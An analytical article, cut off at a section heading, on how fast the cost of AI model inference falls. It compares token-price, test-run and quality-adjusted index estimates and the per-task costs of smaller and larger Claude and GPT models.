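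Across all the tests and thresholds, prices fell at rates of 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The 900-fold rate is an extrapolation from seven months of data. In that time, the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA fell 63-fold across four models, from $7.50 to $0.12, and the fitted line extends that pace to a full year. In the slowest case, the price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on a programming test fell from $3.25 to $0.12 in 18 months.

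Epoch AI left out reasoning models because a price per token would understate what they cost to use. For six of its trends, it also calculated the cost of running the tests, which fell at rates similar to token prices. The largest difference was between a 200-fold and a 400-fold decline a year. In its newsletter article *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI called this dataset less than ideal evidence because it lacked reasoning models and developers might have trained towards the tests.

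### The cost of running a whole test

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, dealt with the token problem by pricing complete test runs. They recovered old prices from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and took the cheapest provider for each model. Epoch AI's logs gave the number of tokens each model had used on a test. Multiplying the two gives the cost of the run, and the researchers fitted this equation to the costs:

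log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit of a score s is ln(s / (1 − s)), which spreads out scores near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost at a constant score. If β₂ is −1.67, the cost falls by a factor of e^1.67, or about 5.3, each year.

The table gives the yearly fall in cost, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets. "Frontier" means models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. The mathematics test is a practice version of the AIME competition.

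| Test | Frontier, all models | Frontier, open models | Every model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6 (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.8 (2.1 to 6.8) |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 (1.9 to 11.3) | 7.0 (3.7 to 13.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7 to 32.2) | Too little data | 1.6 (0.4 to 6.9) |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the frontier results as prices falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The evidence is weakest on software repair, the test closest to paid work. The estimate there rests on 13 observations, and its interval includes no progress.

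Their estimate is well below Epoch AI's median of 50-fold a year. They give three possible reasons: they counted the tokens models used, they had almost ten times as many models per test, and they started later, after what may have been an unusually fast early period. The third reason fits badly with Epoch AI's finding that dropping all data from before 2024 raised its median rate to 200-fold. The growing token use of reasoning models is a more likely reason. Estimates also depend heavily on the test. Erol and colleagues, who introduced the cost per solved task, found a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one set of mathematics problems and a 3.2-fold fall on AIME 2024.

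### How much of the fall comes from better algorithms

Gundlach and colleagues used open models to separate technical progress from other causes of falling prices. Anyone can run an open model and undercut a provider that charges too much, so its lowest price should stay close to the cost of serving it. On both GPQA and the mathematics test, open models on the frontier became a little under five times cheaper each year. After removing a 30% yearly fall in hardware costs, the researchers were left with a yearly improvement of 3.2-fold on GPQA and 3.3-fold on mathematics, which they attribute to algorithms.

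Dividing the rate for all models by the rate for open models gives a rough estimate of how much competition added. From the table's figures, this ratio is 1.2 on GPQA and 2.5 on mathematics, so the split between technology and lower profit margins depends heavily on the test.

Gundlach and his co-authors count better training data, distillation and mixture-of-experts designs as "algorithms", so distillation can explain only part of the threefold gain, and they cannot tell from their data how large a part. The estimate also depends on counting only the best-value models. Across all open models on GPQA, prices fell 1.2-fold a year (interval 0.6 to 2.4), and no fall remained after adjusting for hardware. The researchers suggest this is because developers design many models for speed or other skills.

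In a post earlier in 2025, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues used open models' MMLU-Pro scores to estimate in two ways how fast prices were falling. When they sorted the models into bands by score and followed the cheapest in each, prices fell 7-fold to 28-fold a year, with an average near 12-fold. A regression on all the models gave a fall of 3-fold to 4-fold a year. Input prices were falling almost twice as fast as output prices, which matters for reasoning models because they mostly produce output.

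In the later paper, prices fell much faster at high scores than at low ones. Models in the top band on GPQA became 31 times cheaper a year, and those in the lowest band 1.7 times. Gundlach and colleagues think developers of more capable models may make more use of distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. Another possible reason is that high scores are newer, and prices fall fastest just after a score first becomes available.

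### Records up to 2026

Epoch AI's follow-up supports that second explanation. Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), summarised in Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year, and it fell faster for mathematics (16-fold to 19-fold) than for games (7-fold to 10-fold).

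The cost of reaching a given score falls more slowly over time. Immediately after a model first reaches the score, the cost falls by 66% a quarter, a rate of 75-fold a year. Two years later it falls by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. If the decline slowed evenly between those two points, the cost would drop about 37-fold in the first year and 9-fold in the second. Roodman and Bye suggest that a developer can briefly charge a premium for a new level of ability, until rivals and better technology bring the price down.

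Their main example shows a faster price drop than their average. They estimate that OpenAI's o3 reached 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question, and that GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score just under 18 months later for $0.0004 a question. That is a 725-fold drop, compared with about 47-fold over 18 months at their average rate. They date o3 to 31 January 2025, the day OpenAI released o3-mini, so they may have confused the two models.

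*What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 blog post by the software consultancy CatalystNeuro, makes a similar calculation from Artificial Analysis's cost per task. It found that a given level of ability cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier. As a company blog post, it is a weaker source than Epoch AI's report.

### An index of everything on sale

Economists who measure inflation face the same difficulty with any product that improves quickly, and their methods give a much slower decline in price. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compares two kinds of price index using 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. A matched-model index follows each model's own price from month to month. A hedonic index estimates how price depends on quality across all products on sale, then measures how the price of a constant quality changes. Zhu measured quality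 by combining scores from 64 benchmarks into a single scale.

Between January 2025 and July 2026, the matched-model index fell by only about 7% a year because developers seldom cut the price of a model already on sale. The hedonic index, which adjusts for quality, fell by about 40% a year, with a wide interval of roughly 10% to 59%. The average price of the benchmarked models rose over the period, so the whole quality-adjusted fall came from more capable models arriving at about the same prices as older ones.

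The index also fell in steps. Half of the drop came in February and September 2025, when the new arrivals included DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

The gap between 40% a year (1.7-fold) and 13-fold exists partly because the methods measure different things. Suppose five equally capable models cost $10 each and a sixth is released at $1. The lowest price falls tenfold, but the geometric average falls by only about a third.

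| Source | What falls | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Lowest price per token at a fixed score, without reasoning models | 2023 to early 2025 | 9-fold to 900-fold, median 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a test, frontier models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5-fold to 12-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Lowest cost of a fixed score | From 2023 | 13-fold |
| Zhu | Typical token price at constant ability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |

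A buyer who is free to switch models should care more about the lowest price than the average one, but identifying the lowest price depends on trusting the test. Of the benchmarks that put older and newer models on a common scale, Zhu could check nine, and six showed signs that newer models had seen the questions in training. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of models. But under two of Zhu's three ways of handling measurement error, it roughly halved the part of the price decline that came from rising ability. Under the third, which produced the 40% figure, the effect was smaller and too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

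Zhu also looked for a decline in the price of completed tasks but could not establish one. This does not contradict Roodman and Bye, because the token counts covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier and came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu applied to every earlier month.

### Ability per parameter

Prices depend on margins, hardware and serving methods as well as model size. One way to isolate size is to look at what a model that fits on a single consumer graphics card can do. A card with 24 gigabytes of memory holds at most 48 billion parameters at 4 bits each, with no room left for working memory. In 2025 Epoch AI reported that frontier performance became available on consumer hardware within a year.

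Gundlach and colleagues tracked the smallest number of active parameters with which any model reached a given band of MMLU-Pro scores, a measure closer to computing cost. They treat the price of a model as the number of active parameters it needs multiplied by the cost of serving each one. Distillation, better designs and longer training reduce the number of parameters, and faster methods of generating text reduce the cost of each. The number needed fell over time, at very different speeds for high and low scores.

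Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B scored higher than the company's older Qwen2.5-72B on Artificial Analysis's index, but cost about eleven times as much to run. The newer model, released about seven and a half months later, is a documented student of Alibaba's larger Qwen3 models. It has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token, while Qwen2.5-72B uses all 72 billion. However, it generated about 63 million output tokens on the index, which cost $38 at 60 cents per million. Qwen2.5-72B generated about 8.5 million, which cost $3.40 at 40 cents per million.

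Models can also catch up with the frontier without being small. Epoch AI found that the most capable open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Some of the leading open models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, are enormous, so the short gap is evidence about competition and shared know-how more than about small models.

### Were the past gains one-time?

Some causes of falling prices cannot continue indefinitely. Gundlach and colleagues point out that competition can push a price down only to the cost of supply. They thought that most of the 100-fold and 1,000-fold declines came from such market effects, and that the trend for all models was already slowing towards the trend for open ones. Erdil noted that developers could also adopt the Chinchilla recipe only once, and the first reasoning models may have produced a similar one-time jump. That would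 fit Zhu's finding of a large step in the index in the month DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini came out.

Subsidies are another possible explanation for the price decline. Nils Lehr, commenting on the article by Roodman and Bye, asked how much of the decline is due to investors covering AI companies' losses, which price records alone cannot show.

Successors also seem to arrive too soon after their parents for steady progress to be the main reason they have been such good value. At threefold progress a year, a model released two months after its parent should be only 1.2 times cheaper for the same ability. At 13-fold progress it should be 1.5 times cheaper, and even at the 75-fold rate that follows a new high score, only about 2 times cheaper. Claude Sonnet 4.5 arrived eight weeks after Opus 4.1 at a fifth of its token price. A price difference that large suggests that the parent had a high margin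 or was inefficient, or that the successor uses more tokens.

An inefficient parent model makes its successor's gains look larger than progress alone would produce. Suppose, as an invented example, that a flagship needs 1,000 billion active parameters for an ability that a well-designed rival of the same date reaches with 400 billion, and that progress cuts the number an efficient model needs threefold a year. A year later, a successor needs 133 billion. It is 7.5 times smaller than the flagship, but a factor of 2.5 comes from the flagship's inefficiency and a factor of three from progress. If the next flagship is as efficient as it could be, a successor a year later would be only three times smaller at the same rate of progress.

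The sharpest argument over this point was about training computation rather than prices. A late-2025 estimate used Epoch AI's figures for training computation and Artificial Analysis's index to track the least computation any model had needed to reach each level of ability. The requirement fell 57-fold a year by a weighted average, which people round to 60, and 16-fold by the median. Earlier research on pretraining alone had found about a threefold yearly fall. The author called this catch-up progress, meaning how fast others can reproduce an existing ability. Catch-up progress can be faster than progress at the frontier because existing models can generate training data for new ones.

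A critic objected that two models, xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, drove the result. The critic argued that their developers had used huge amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods, so anyone who matched them later looked like a rapid innovator. The critic therefore wanted one rate for catching up with Grok or Llama and another for GPT, Claude or Gemini. Grok 3 was the first model in the dataset to reach a score of 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it about a week later with far less estimated computation. The fitted decline at that score was about 30,000-fold a year.

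When the author reran the calculation without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. Three levels that never involved either model showed declines of 17-fold, 26-fold and 17-fold a year. The critic then conceded that the original claim was wrong, but still thought the average had fallen a lot for the removal of so few models, and trusted the median more. The two ended with similar forecasts for the year to September 2026. The author expected a 20-fold fall in the computation needed to reach a particular score, and the critic expected about 13-fold. Artificial Analysis has since changed what its index contains, which makes the forecasts hard to check.

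This exchange weakens the one-time argument but does not refute it. Inefficient parents exaggerate the decline at some levels, but the trend was still fast without the two most obvious cases. Outsiders cannot run the same check on OpenAI's or Anthropic's flagships, because the companies do not publish how much computation they used in training. The estimate also used reasoning models' scores at their highest effort and ignored what that effort costs users, so a 16-fold fall in the cost of making a model need not mean an equal fall in the cost of using one.

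Some evidence points to a slower gain that has lasted much longer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets the 3.2-fold estimate from *The Price of Progress* beside an older measurement in image recognition, where the computation needed for a fixed accuracy fell about 2.5-fold a year, halving about every nine months, over roughly a decade from 2012. The two estimates come from different technologies and kinds of data, and both have wide intervals. A gain of two to four times a year would still make successors cheaper, but much more slowly than buyers became used to in 2024 and 2025.

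### Ord and Epoch AI on the cost of long answers

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI's economics, gives a different reason to expect expensive models. According to Epoch AI's summary of his argument, reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. Developers pay for training once and spread the cost over all their users, but longer outputs raise the cost of every use.

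Ord also argues that reinforcement learning is an inefficient use of computation. OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model, included two charts of scores on AIME. The score rose from around 20% to around 80% with 100 times more computation while answering, and from around 33% to around 66% with 100 times more reinforcement learning. The second chart's slope is about half the first's, so matching the effect of 100 times more computation while answering would take about 10,000 (100 × 100) times more reinforcement learning.

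In a February 2026 reply, Epoch AI agreed that harder tasks often need more steps, and that spending more on answering is often the better investment for tasks a model can already do. But it considered the 10,000 figure unreliable, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the charts' axes and Ord had estimated the slopes from a handful of points. In other research, changing the training algorithm had more than doubled the slope, though at far smaller scales.

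Its main objection was that the cost of a given ability falls over time. Ord had looked at models that were the best available when they came out, which leaves out the cheaper models that follow. Epoch AI estimates that the cost then falls very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year. If a task cost $50,000 when a model first managed it, a 10-fold yearly decline would bring it to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

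Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini at high effort used about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27%. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million. The cost fell roughly threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

This supports the reply to Ord, since the newer model needed far fewer steps. It is weak evidence that small successors are better value, because GPT-5.2 at low effort solved the problems for less money despite its higher token price. Token use fell 8.6-fold but cost fell only threefold, so each GPT-5.2 token must have cost nearly three times as much as an o4-mini token.

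Ord's concern and Epoch AI's reply are about different quantities, and Gundlach and colleagues measured both. The cost of reaching a fixed score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running whichever model held the top score rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. In their example, computation becomes ten times cheaper but one more percentage point takes a hundred times as much of it, so the best result costs ten times as much as before.

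Higher spending also explains part of the progress in scores. Among frontier models on GPQA, the yearly improvement was about half as large once the researchers held the cost of the test constant. On the mathematics and software tests, it fell by only about 15% to 20%, possibly because reinforcement learning improved those skills without lengthening answers as much. That would fit poorly with Ord's account.

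Whether a high first price matters also depends on what it would cost to pay a person to do the same task. Epoch AI credits the researcher Ryan Greenblatt with pointing out that this is often the relevant comparison. A $50 run that replaces a day of skilled work may be a bargain, even if the same run would cost $5 a year later.

Epoch AI conceded that there is probably a size below which no amount of distillation gives a model strong general ability as an agent, so the decline in prices could slow as small models approach it. It also wrote that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. If that is right, the price of dependable work has fallen more slowly than the yearly rates in these datasets, which are all based on benchmark scores.

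## Cost per completed task in releases since late 2025

Price records combine models from all developers. To compare a smaller model with a larger one from the same developer, a buyer needs the cost per task of both, on the same tests and at stated effort settings. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) began publishing cost per task for every model it tests.

Anthropic and OpenAI each sell models in four sizes. From smallest to largest, Anthropic's are Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable, and OpenAI's are Luna, Terra, Sol and Astra. Neither company publishes parameter counts, so this order is based on the models' prices and the companies' descriptions of them.

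The table compares pairs of models from one developer on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines about ten tests of office work, coding, science and knowledge. Each model ran at its highest effort setting, called "max".

| Smaller model | Larger model | Index version | Smaller model's score | Cost per task, smaller and larger | Smaller model's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5, standard price | Opus 4.8 | 4.1 | 3 points lower | $2.29, $1.97 | About 15% more |
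| Sonnet 5, reduced price | Opus 4.8 | 4.1 | 3 points lower | $1.53, $1.80 | 15% less |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.1 | 8 points lower | $0.21, $1.04 | 80% less |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.1 | 4 points lower | $0.55, $1.04 | 47% less |
| Opus 5 | Fable 5 | 4.1 | 1 point higher | $2.03, $2.75 | 26% less |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | 4.3.2 | 1 point lower | $0.72, $3.26 | 78% less |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | 5 | 2 points lower | $1.27, $6.24 | 80% less |
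| Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.1 | 5 | Higher | $10.04, $13.04 | 23% less |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | 5 | Equal | About $0.94, $6.24 | About 85% less |

OpenAI released the three GPT-5.6 models together, so Luna and Terra are not successors to Sol. The Fable figures include some work by a smaller model, because Anthropic's servers pass certain requests from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8.

### Costs from different index versions

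Scores and costs per task are comparable only within one version of the index. Opus 5.5 scored 58 at $5.98 a task on version 4.3.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*. On version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on 27 October, it scored 58 again but cost $10.04 a task, although its token prices had not changed. Sonnet 5 scored 53 on version 4.1 and 38 on version 4.3.2.

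The company also changed how it calculated cost per task. In June it divided a model's total bill by the number of tasks, but by the autumn it was weighting each test's average cost by that test's share of the index.

The measured cost of a single version also changes over time. Artificial Analysis put Opus 4.8 at $1.78 a task in mid-June and $1.80 in late July. Between those dates, The Decoder's *Claude Sonnet 5 continues Anthropic's pattern of hiding price increases* gave $1.97, taken from an Artificial Analysis chart. Fable 5 went from $3.25 to $2.75 over about five weeks. These changes probably come from new measurements of how much input each provider serves from cache. Most of the cost differences in the table are much larger.

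### Claude Opus 4.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5

The pattern first showed signs of weakening before these measurements existed. In autumn 2025, Anthropic's smaller model was the better buy. Sonnet 4.5 scored 63 on the index used at the time, while the larger Opus 4.1 scored 59 and cost five times as much per token, according to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*. Opus 4.5 came out in November and scored 70, at a third of Opus 4.1's price.

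Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.5 at medium effort matched Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified with 76% fewer output tokens. At high effort, it scored 4.3 points higher with 48% fewer output tokens. Opus 4.5 cost $25 per million output tokens, 1.67 times Sonnet 4.5's price of $15. The output bill for Opus was therefore about 40% of Sonnet's at medium effort (0.24 × 1.67) and 87% at high effort (0.52 × 1.67).

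These figures leave out input, for which Anthropic also charged 1.67 times as much with Opus as with Sonnet. If both models read the same amount, Opus was cheaper at medium effort only if output made up more than 53% of Sonnet's bill, and at high effort only if it made up more than 83%. Input usually makes up most of an agent's bill, which makes Opus less likely to be cheaper. But a model that produces less output often takes fewer steps and so rereads less, which would reduce Opus's input bill.

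Artificial Analysis's token counts can't confirm the claim either. Opus 4.5 used 48 million output tokens on the index in November, and Artificial Analysis (2026) gave 25 million for Sonnet 4.5 the following February, but the company had launched a new version of the index in between, so the two counts aren't directly comparable. The claim remains Anthropic's own result on one coding test, though it does show what a larger model can do once users can turn its effort down.

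### Claude Sonnet 5 and the price that decided the result

Sonnet 5 came out on 30 June 2026 at standard prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25 for the larger Opus 4.8. *Claude Sonnet 5* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Sonnet 5 costs $2.29 per task, about 15% more than Opus 4.8 and about twice as much as its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6.

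Every Sonnet price, including the prices for writing to and reading from the cache, was 60% of the Opus price. The break-even rule with a single token ratio therefore applies exactly:

token ratio = cost ratio ÷ price ratio = 1.15 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.9

This is an average over all token types, weighted by their share of the bill. At 60% of the price, Sonnet 5 could have used up to 1.67 times as many tokens as Opus 4.8 without costing more. Sonnet 4.6 probably stayed within that limit, since in February it used 74 million output tokens on the index and Opus 4.6 used 58 million, a ratio of 1.28.

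Anthropic launched Sonnet 5 at a temporary price of $2 for input and $10 for output, which it planned to end on 1 September. Artificial Analysis used the standard price in its June article. The temporary price lowers the price ratio from 0.6 to 0.4, and 0.4 × 1.9 is about 0.77, so Sonnet 5 becomes the cheaper model per task. Artificial Analysis used the temporary price in its July chart, where Sonnet 5 cost $1.53 a task and Opus 4.8 cost $1.80. If Opus 4.8 costs between $1.80 and $1.97 a task, the two models would cost the same at a Sonnet 5 input price between $2.36 and $2.58, with its other prices in proportion.

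The discount appears to have outlasted its end date. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (28 September 2026) still lists the price of Sonnet 5 as $2 and $10, so few buyers, if any, can have paid the standard price that made Sonnet 5 the more expensive model.

On 24 July, less than four weeks after Sonnet 5 came out, Anthropic released the larger Opus 5 at the same token prices as Opus 4.8. In Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026), the new model at its "high" and "xhigh" (extra high) effort settings outperforms Sonnet 5 and costs less per task. This holds even against Sonnet 5's discounted $1.53, so it doesn't depend on which Sonnet price is right.

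### Why a smaller model can use more tokens

One cause is longer reasoning. At maximum effort, Sonnet 5 wrote about 40% more output tokens per task than Sonnet 4.6. Extra turns matter more for agents, and on two tests of office work Sonnet 5 took about three times as many turns as Sonnet 4.6.

Turns are expensive because an agent rereads its history at each one. If every turn adds k tokens to the history, the agent rereads about k × n(n − 1) ÷ 2 tokens over n turns, so tripling the turns multiplies the rereading by about nine. In the invented example below, each turn adds 3,000 tokens, of which the model wrote 500. The example uses Sonnet 5's standard prices per million tokens, which are $0.30 for reading from the cache, $3.75 for writing to it and $15 for output.

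| | 20 turns | 60 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading history | 570,000 tokens, $0.17 | 5,310,000 tokens, $1.59 |
| Adding new material to the cache | 60,000 tokens, $0.23 | 180,000 tokens, $0.68 |
| Output | 10,000 tokens, $0.15 | 30,000 tokens, $0.45 |
| Total | $0.55 | $2.72 |

Taking three times as many turns cost five times as much. Agents can limit this growth by summarising earlier turns, but they may lose details they need later.

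A weaker model may also need extra turns to fix its mistakes, for example by rereading files after a failed test and trying again. Token totals don't separate these retries from useful work. Some of the extra work was useful, since Sonnet 5 finished slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 on both office-work tests.

Larger models don't always take fewer turns. On GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks from 44 occupations, GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, GPT-5.6 Sol took 45, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 took 60 each. Astra also scored about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol. Elo ratings come from head-to-head comparisons, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of them. Astra's early stopping saved tokens but apparently lowered quality somewhat. The number of turns seems to depend at least as much on how a developer trains a model to pace itself as on the model's size.

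A new tokeniser can also raise the token count without the model doing any extra work. According to The Decoder, Anthropic changed tokenisers with Opus 4.7, and the same text became about 30% more tokens. One developer measured increases of 32.5% to 47%. This makes a new model look more expensive than its predecessor, but it can't explain a gap between two models with the same tokeniser.

Generating more tokens also takes more time. In June, Sonnet 4.6 took 13.5 minutes to generate its output for an average task, and Opus 4.8 took 6.4 minutes.

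### Effort settings turn the comparison into one between curves

A model's cost at a target score is the cost of its cheapest effort setting that reaches that score. A smaller model can therefore be better value than a larger one at one score and worse at another.

On version 5, Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort for $0.98 a task and 58 at maximum effort for $10.04, so each extra point raised the cost by about 11% on average. At that rate, lowering effort enough to lose three points would cut the cost by about a quarter, so two models that differ by three points at maximum effort can't be ranked by those costs alone. Effort also affects scores more on harder tests. Between versions 4.3 and 5, the gap between GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at its lowest and highest settings grew from 10 points to 20, and Sonnet 5.5's grew from 20 to 29.

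GPT-5.6 Terra is the clearest case of a model that looks like reasonable value at one setting but not when all settings are compared. At maximum effort, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) gives Sol a score of 59 for $1.04, Terra 55 for $0.55 and Luna 51 for $0.21. But the company's *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) shows that for every Terra setting, some setting of Sol or Luna either scored higher for no more money or matched its score for less.

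Luna's best score was 51, so Sol must have been the model that beat Terra's best setting. At one of its lower settings, Sol must have scored at least 55 for no more than $0.55. That setting therefore cut Sol's cost roughly in half while lowering its score by at most four points.

Terra was poor value because half of Sol's price was too small a discount for its drop in ability. Sol users could save a similar amount by turning the effort down. Token use was not the main problem. Terra's prices were half of Sol's and its cost per task was 53% of Sol's, so it used only about 6% more tokens per task. Luna, at a fifth of Sol's prices, used about as many tokens as Sol.

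Terra's position against its rivals worsened. On version 4.3 in September, Artificial Analysis found that Terra and GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, both scored 42, but Terra cost $1.40 a task and GLM-5.3-Flash cost $0.25. Luna scored 38 at $0.18 a task. Terra scored four points more than Luna but cost nearly eight times as much, up from about two and a half times in July.

Mid-sized models sometimes do better. GPT-6.1 Terra cost $0.96 a task, the least of the ten highest-scoring models that Artificial Analysis showed at the launch of version 5. It scored 42% on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a project's maintainer would accept the model's code. GPT-6 Astra got the same score, but its average cost on the index was more than six times as high.

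### Opus models against the larger Fable

Anthropic's Opus models fit the pattern more consistently. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, and six weeks later Opus 5 tied with it at 26% lower cost. Artificial Analysis places Opus 5 in a smaller size class and found that it still trailed Fable 5 on factual knowledge.

The saving was larger on AA-Briefcase, a test of weeks-long office projects involving thousands of files. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the smaller model does better at three settings.

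| Model and effort | Elo rating | Cost per task | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 1574 | $22.30 | – |
| Opus 5, max | 1720 | $17.79 | 103 |
| Opus 5, xhigh | 1693 | $14.26 | 91 |
| Opus 5, high | 1606 | $10.41 | 76 |

At high effort, Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Fable 5 at less than half the cost. At the maximum setting, the one headlines usually quote, the saving was 20%. At medium effort Opus 5 scored 1470, well below Fable 5, so the advantage did not extend to its cheapest settings.

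Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September, a few weeks after Fable 5.1. Anthropic charged $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, 60% less than for Fable 5.1 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). Opus 5.5 also led version 5 of the index. At maximum effort, however, it cost only 23% less per task than Fable 5.1. A 60% discount on every kind of token would imply that it used about 1.9 times as many tokens as Fable 5.1, the same ratio that made Sonnet 5 more expensive than Opus 4.8. The true ratio is probably lower, because Anthropic had just cut Fable's price for reading cached input by 75%.

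Anthropic said that typical work costs about 40% less with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5. The 20% cut in the main prices accounts for half of that. The rest must come from using fewer tokens and from cached input, whose price fell 60%, from $0.50 to $0.20 per million tokens.

### The rumour about Opus 4.7 and Mythos

Results like these lead people to guess that Anthropic distils its Opus models from larger ones. The best-known guess is that it distilled Opus 4.7 from Mythos Preview, its strongest model, which only selected companies could use when Anthropic released Opus 4.7. This is possible, since Mythos existed first and was more capable.

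No known statement from Anthropic confirms it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* reports that the company admitted Opus 4.7 fell short of Mythos on benchmarks, and that it planned to use the new release to test safeguards it wanted before releasing Mythos-class models widely. Neither point is about how Anthropic trained Opus 4.7. A separate rumour claimed that the company had weakened Opus 4.6 to free computing power for Mythos, but Anthropic denied that any of its changes had that purpose.

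Anthropic describes its training data too broadly to show whether one model was distilled from another. According to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, it listed the sources for Opus 4.5 as the web, third parties, contractors, users and its own internal operations. The internal data could include text written by other Claude models, but the list doesn't name a teacher model. Any such link between Mythos and the smaller Opus 4.7 is therefore speculation. Even a confirmed link would be weak evidence about value, because most buyers could not choose Mythos Preview instead.

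### Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna

Sonnet 5.5 was released six days after Opus 5.5 and scored 56 on version 4.3.2 of the Intelligence Index, two points below Opus. It also generated more output tokens per task than any other model Artificial Analysis had measured, according to the company's post in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 56 on the Intelligence Index* (2026).

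At launch, Sonnet 5.5 could use only about 1.6 times as many tokens as Opus 5.5 before costing more. Its main token prices were half of Opus 5.5's, but cached input cost $0.20 per million tokens for both models. In October Anthropic halved that price for Sonnet 5.5 and said most agent tasks would cost about 20% less, so cached input must have made up about 40% of the bill for those tasks. With the same tokens, Opus 5.5 would then have cost 1.6 times as much as Sonnet 5.5 at launch (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2). The October cut raised that ratio to about 2.

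Artificial Analysis measured the record token count at maximum effort, so it doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's statement that Sonnet 5.5 typically needs far fewer tokens than Sonnet 5 for the same work and costs up to 30% less per task. A buyer who runs Sonnet 5.5 at maximum effort on everything could pay more than one who runs the larger Opus 5.5 at a middle setting.

The list price clearly fell with Haiku 5.5, released in early October. Prompts of up to 100,000 tokens cost a tenth of what they did with Haiku 4.5, and longer prompts cost half as much. *Claude新Haiku发布！暴击GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology news outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that Anthropic matched the price of GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's smallest GPT-6 model, and that Haiku beat Luna on every test in Anthropic's published results.

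| Test and effort | Haiku 4.5, max | Haiku 5.5, low | Haiku 5.5, max |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.1 (operating a computer) | 15.7%, $1.45 | 42.0%, $0.07 | 72.4%, $0.61 |
| GDPval-AA v2.1 (professional tasks) | 735 Elo, $0.24 | 1125 Elo, $0.01 | 1620 Elo, $0.87 |

On OSWorld, Haiku 5.5 at low effort did far better than Haiku 4.5 for about a twentieth of the cost. On the professional tasks, Haiku 5.5's maximum setting cost 3.6 times as much as Haiku 4.5's. Since token prices were 50% to 90% lower, that implies it used between 7 and 36 times as many tokens. Part of the increase comes from a new tokeniser, which splits the same text into more tokens, especially for code, tables and languages other than English.

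Haiku 5.5 was still not a substitute for a larger Claude model. It scored 36 on version 5 at maximum effort, while Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 were more than ten points ahead of most rivals. Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest setting for $0.98 a task. Among small models, Meta's Muse Ember matched Haiku's 36 in November at a third of the cost per task, according to a headline on Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

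A small model can still lower the cost of using a large one, a saving that a table of single models doesn't show. The coding company Cognition built an agent in which Opus 5.5 directs the work and copies of Haiku 5.5 carry out parts of it. According to 量子位, the pair scored 66.2% on FrontierCode, higher than either model alone.

### GPT-6 Astra and the Sol models that followed it

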